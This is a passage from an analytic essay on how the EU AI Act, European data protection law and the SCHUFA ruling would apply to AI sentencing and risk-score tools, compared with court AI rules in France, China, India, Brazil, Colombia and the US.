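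Two entries on the list matter for sentencing. The first covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The second covers systems that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending. The Commission's examples of these include tools for criminal courts, probation officers and prisons. The table shows how the draft would treat some typical tools.

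| Tool | Treatment in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or the reasons for it | High-risk |
| Picks precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk |
| Estimates reoffending for a criminal court | High-risk, with no exemption available |
| Sorts convictions and probation reports into a file | Exempt as a preparatory task |
| Points out facts that a judge's finished draft overlooks | Exempt as an improvement to completed human work |
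| Polishes the style of a judge's draft | Exempt for the same reason |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not on the list |

Promising that a judge will make the final decision does not change a tool's class. Under the Commission's draft, the class depends only on whether the tool's intended purpose is on the list, and a provider can't get a listed purpose exempted "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Ben Green complained that agencies defend faulty tools by pointing to the person who has the last word. Under the Commission's reading, that defence would already fail when the tool is classified.

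Because the test is based on a program's purpose, it can miss serious harm. A transcription program that drops the word "not" from a defendant's testimony could do more damage than a bad suggestion about precedent. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page accepts that transcription errors may affect fundamental rights, but still leaves such programs off the list because they don't analyse or evaluate anything.

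A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless parts. One example in the draft is a system that extracts the facts of a claim, finds similar past cases and suggests text for the decision. The first function would be exempt by itself, but the Commission assesses the three together and treats the whole as high-risk. A European version of the Hainan system, which extracts key facts and helps draft the judgment, would also be high-risk.

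The Rotterdam trial is harder to classify because the judges had already chosen the sentence and the AI drafted only the explanation, which might count as improving completed human work. But the exemption for language editing assumes that a judge wrote the text and that the software doesn't change its content. A tool that writes the reasons supplies content, so it is probably still high-risk.

### The checker of 2019 under European rules

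The sentence predictor that Chen and colleagues proposed is harder to classify, because they wanted it to check a result that a judge had already reached. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four exemptions. They cover:

- narrow procedural tasks
- improvements to completed human work
- the detection of patterns in past decisions, or of departures from them
- preparatory tasks.

The third comes with a condition. The system must not be meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment "without proper human review".

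A program that flags unusual sentences detects departures from a pattern, as the third exemption describes. If other judges then properly review each flagged sentence, the provider could argue that the condition is met. The Commission's court examples don't include such a tool. The closest is a program that points out overlooked facts. That program is exempt only if it doesn't suggest how to answer the questions it raises, and a predicted term of 18 months does suggest an answer.

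The exemptions also require that the system pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A checker that never influenced an outcome would be useless, so its provider would have to argue that the reviewing judges cause any change and the software only prompts them to look. *Loomis* raises a similar difficulty by letting judges consider a score as long as it does not determine the result.

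Risk scores do not qualify for any of the exemptions, because the Act always treats systems that profile people as high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour. A reoffending score plainly does this. A sentence predictor forecasts what a court will do, but it may use facts about the defendant, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it is profiling. If it isn't, sentence prediction, the use that started this dispute, might escape the strict rules that apply to every court risk score.

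The Act does ban using AI to predict, solely from profiling or a personality assessment, that a person will commit an offence. According to the European Commission, reoffending tools fall outside this ban in the draft because "verifiable facts" already link the person to a crime. One of its examples is a score for young suspects whom the police have detained but no court has convicted.

This safeguard is weak if one accepts the argument for individual treatment, because an arrest or conviction exempts the tool from the ban even though the score may depend mostly on age and other facts about groups.

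Some scores may fall outside the Act because they do not meet its definition of AI. The definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act may therefore not cover a points total that a probation officer can add up by hand, even if judges give it as much weight as a neural network's prediction.

### What human oversight has to include

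Recital 61 of the EU AI Act states that AI can support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and is not binding by itself. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that assists judges, but no article expressly bans a machine judge. Lawyers who wanted to stop one would also need to rely on data protection law and the right to a fair trial.

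The binding rule on oversight concerns how a high-risk system is built. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it do several things:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
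- stop it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives judges the power to disregard the output, which would rule out a system that forced its figure on them, but it does not specify how easy disregarding the output must be. On some Chinese platforms, a judge has to explain every departure to the court's leadership but can still technically disregard the software. The Act requires oversight that suits the risk and the context, so a European regulator might object to such an arrangement, although Article 14 does not address it directly.

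The experiment on Wisconsin's warning suggests that awareness of automation bias is an even weaker protection. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Caseload is part of that context. A provider can write a good manual and add a clear override button, but it can't give an overloaded judge more time for each case.

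Courts, as users of the system, have their own duties under the Act, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone from a distance, for example by their face, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. It does not require this for a risk score that could lengthen a prison term. A second reading would not suit every case, since a forecast can't be confirmed in the way a face can, but a second person could at least check the facts that went into the score.

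### A later starting date

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply to courts. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They will now apply to the uses described above from December 2, 2027.

Generally, the requirements apply to a system already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. A court that introduced a sentencing tool in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk requirements applied. The extra time is reasonable for a system that would be expensive to replace, but it also benefits suppliers who get a tool into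 the courts just before the earlier date.

### Decisions without a person

European data protection law already restricts automated decisions, whether or not they involve AI. Article 22 of the general law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards.

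Criminal courts, police and prisons in the EU generally come under the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive rather than the GDPR. EU countries had to write the Directive into their own legislation. Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision. The authorising law must protect the person's rights, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. Consent is not an exception, which makes sense because a prisoner offered a quick automated decision is in a poor position to refuse.

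The Directive therefore does not completely forbid automatic sentencing. Under Article 11, a parliament could let software pass sentence if the defendant could then ask for a person to intervene. Huq's criticism of appeals would apply here, since the defendants who ask for review may not be the ones who were wrongly sentenced. Constitutional law and the right to an independent tribunal would probably still prevent such a plan.

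Article 11 also bars solely automated decisions from relying on sensitive facts such as ethnicity, religion and health without suitable safeguards. It bans profiling that leads to discrimination on such grounds, with no exception for accurate forecasts. This ban would not automatically settle a dispute like the one over COMPAS, because a court would first have to decide which difference in error rates counts as discrimination.

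### When the score is the decision

Both rules seem to leave a large gap, because a decision is not solely automated if a machine produces a score and a judge signs the result, however little the judge thought about it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), narrowed this gap in a case about credit.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is usually called the SCHUFA case, after a German company that scores people's ability to repay loans. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

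The court worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score without human involvement, so this was met.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

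The score was itself an automated decision because the lender drew "strongly" on it, so the court did not need to ask whether anyone at the bank had looked at the application.

The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Loomis had faced similar secrecy about his risk score in Wisconsin.

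### What SCHUFA would mean for sentencing

If a probation service sends judges a risk score and in practice nobody with a high score avoids prison, the score itself would be the automated decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA. Even if a judge signed the sentence, the score would be unlawful unless legislation authorised it with proper safeguards.

The same reasoning fits some criminal cases, such as those under Louisiana's parole rule, although EU law does not apply there. A bad credit score almost always ended a loan application, but a good one did not guarantee a loan. Similarly, a moderate or high TIGER score ends a prisoner's chance of parole, while a low score only leads to a hearing. Prisoners who are refused a hearing also don't get the human intervention that European law requires as a minimum.

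Advice that judges often reject, such as Virginia's recommendations for diversion, is much less likely to qualify.

In cases between these examples, it is hard to tell how strongly a judge draws on a score, because the rate at which judges agree with a tool doesn't show how often it changed their decisions. Suppose a tool recommends prison in 100 cases and judges follow it in 95. If they would have chosen prison in 93 of those 95 cases anyway, the tool changed two results. If they would have chosen it in only 50, the tool changed 45. This problem matters less for a bank that knows little about an applicant beyond the score than for a judge who has a whole case file. To apply SCHUFA to sentencing, a court would need a comparison like Dane County's between decisions made with and without the score, and few court systems collect the data for one.

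The judgment's legal reach is also limited, because the CJEU answered a question about credit agencies and contracts under Article 22 of the GDPR and did not interpret Article 11 of the Directive, which is worded differently. The two provisions have a similar purpose and both refer to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a defendant could argue that they should be interpreted the same way. The CJEU could reply that judges, unlike bank staff, hear both sides and must give reasons that a higher court can review.

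The CJEU's concern about evasion is also weaker if a court runs the software itself. In SCHUFA, one company had the information needed to explain the score, and another made the final decision. A court with its own tool could explain both the score and the decision, though it would still have to show that its judges really decide.

### What France banned

Article 33 of France's Law 2019-222, a 2019 justice reform, forbids reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Leins and colleagues described the law more broadly, as a ban on algorithmic analysis of any judge's decision.

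A company may therefore analyse thousands of French burglary sentences and predict the usual term, as long as it does not link the results to named judges. Someone could build the 2019 prison-term model with French data without violating Article 33, since that model predicts what courts do in general. Selling a chart that shows which judge in Lyon gives the longest sentences would violate it.

France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, noting that the legislature wanted to prevent pressure on judges and attempts to choose a favourable court. Those aims are reasonable, but researchers who published comparisons of named French judges would risk prosecution, and much of the evidence that sentences depend on who the judge is comes from comparing individual judges.

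An older French rule matters more for sentencing. Since 1978, France's data protection law has prohibited court decisions that involve assessing someone's behaviour from being based on automated processing meant to evaluate their personality. The rule, now Article 47 of that law, does not include the word "solely". On a strict reading, a judge who lengthened a sentence because of a COMPAS score would break it, even after considering everything else. A looser reading would allow the score as one item among many, because the decision would be based on the rest. The rule is closer than Article 33 to the position Leins and colleagues were considering, but it concerns judgments about a person's character and conduct, so it might not cover a prediction of the usual sentence.

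### Rules outside the EU

China's Supreme People's Court issued its main opinion on AI in courts in December 2022. Under that opinion, AI may not decide in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and its results are for reference only. Judges remain responsible for their rulings and may stop using an AI tool at any time. The country's top judge repeated in March 2026 that AI only assists. This rule does not prevent strong pressure on judges to follow the software, as the alerts to their superiors show.

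The High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a stricter policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. Judges there may not use AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment, but they may use approved tools for other work. Courts must record each use and how a person checked the result. Read literally, the policy would bar a judge from using a predicted sentence even as a starting point. The records are useful because an auditor could check them for judges who relied on AI too much, though they depend on judges reporting their own use honestly.

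Under Resolution 615 of March 2025, Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, lets them use AI to help draft decisions if a judge reviews the result and stays fully responsible. Courts may not support a judicial decision with systems that evaluate people's personality, characteristics or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending. This rules out COMPAS scores. The resolution also bans systems that make users absolutely dependent on the proposed result, with no way to change or review it.

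The Brazilian rule treats a risk score as more dangerous than a draft judgment. A judge can edit a draft line by line and the defendant can challenge what it says, while a score built from group data gives them less to edit or dispute. Many people would rank the two the other way, because a draft can influence every part of a judgment and a score is one number.

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling in which a Cartagena judge had included answers from ChatGPT. The case was about medical costs for a child with autism. The court found no breach of due process, because the judge had consulted the chatbot after reaching and explaining a decision. It told judges to be open about their use of AI, check its output, protect private data and never let it replace their own reasoning. It also ordered the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidance.

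The order of work was decisive there and important in Rotterdam. Higher courts have good reason to examine it because it may leave evidence, such as a dated draft or a chat history. Proof that the judge decided first makes reliance on the AI less likely, although the judge might still have changed course after reading its answer.

In interim guidance issued in July 2025, the US federal judiciary's administrative office cautioned judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, and told users to check its output. The office left individual courts to set their own policies. The same year, five judges and the researcher Maura Grossman published more detailed advice in *The Sedona Conference Journal* and warned about automation bias. These documents mostly address chatbots and legal research. State rulings such as *Loomis* remain more specific about risk scores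 at sentencing.

In its guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, UNESCO also treats AI as a support for human judges, not a replacement. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued in a 2025 report that AI should not replace judges, and stressed that the judiciary should control how courts adopt it. Judicial control addresses the danger of a government controlling sentencing through software, but it helps less where the judiciary's own leaders use the software to control judges.

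### Where the rules agree and what they leave open

The rules compared below all keep the final decision with a person, at least by default. They disagree about advice.

| Rule | What it forbids or discourages | Limit on advice |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No express ban on a machine judge, though a recital rejects one | The overseer must be able to disregard it |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive | Solely automated adverse decisions, unless a law allows them with safeguards | None stated, though courts might borrow the reasoning in SCHUFA |
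| France's data protection law | Basing a court's assessment of behaviour on an automated personality evaluation | Such an evaluation may not be the basis |
| China's 2022 opinion | AI deciding in place of a judge | For reference only |
| Kerala's 2025 policy | Using AI to reach findings or judgments | No advice on the outcome |
| Brazil's 2025 resolution | AI decisions without a judge's review | No reoffending predictions as support for a decision |
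| Colombia's 2024 ruling | AI replacing the judge's reasoning | The judge must disclose and check it |
| US federal guidance of 2025 | Delegating decisions to AI | Users must check it |

None of these rules specifies how much weight permitted advice should carry. Kerala and Brazil give no weight to some outputs. SCHUFA suggests a maximum, since advice that settles almost every case becomes a decision, but the CJEU did not say how much less influence advice must have to remain advice. The American rulings discuss weight more directly, but they also use only general terms such as "appropriate" and "determinative".

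The lack of a fixed weight for scores is understandable, since a set percentage would apply even when the model lacked a crucial fact. But lawmakers could require judges to disclose how much weight they gave a score. Article 86 of the AI Act partly does this. A person adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask whoever used the system for a clear explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. If European courts apply this to sentencing, a judge should have to say more than "I considered the score". A defendant in Zilly's position could ask whether the score added six months, though the answer would depend on how well the judge understood their own reasoning.
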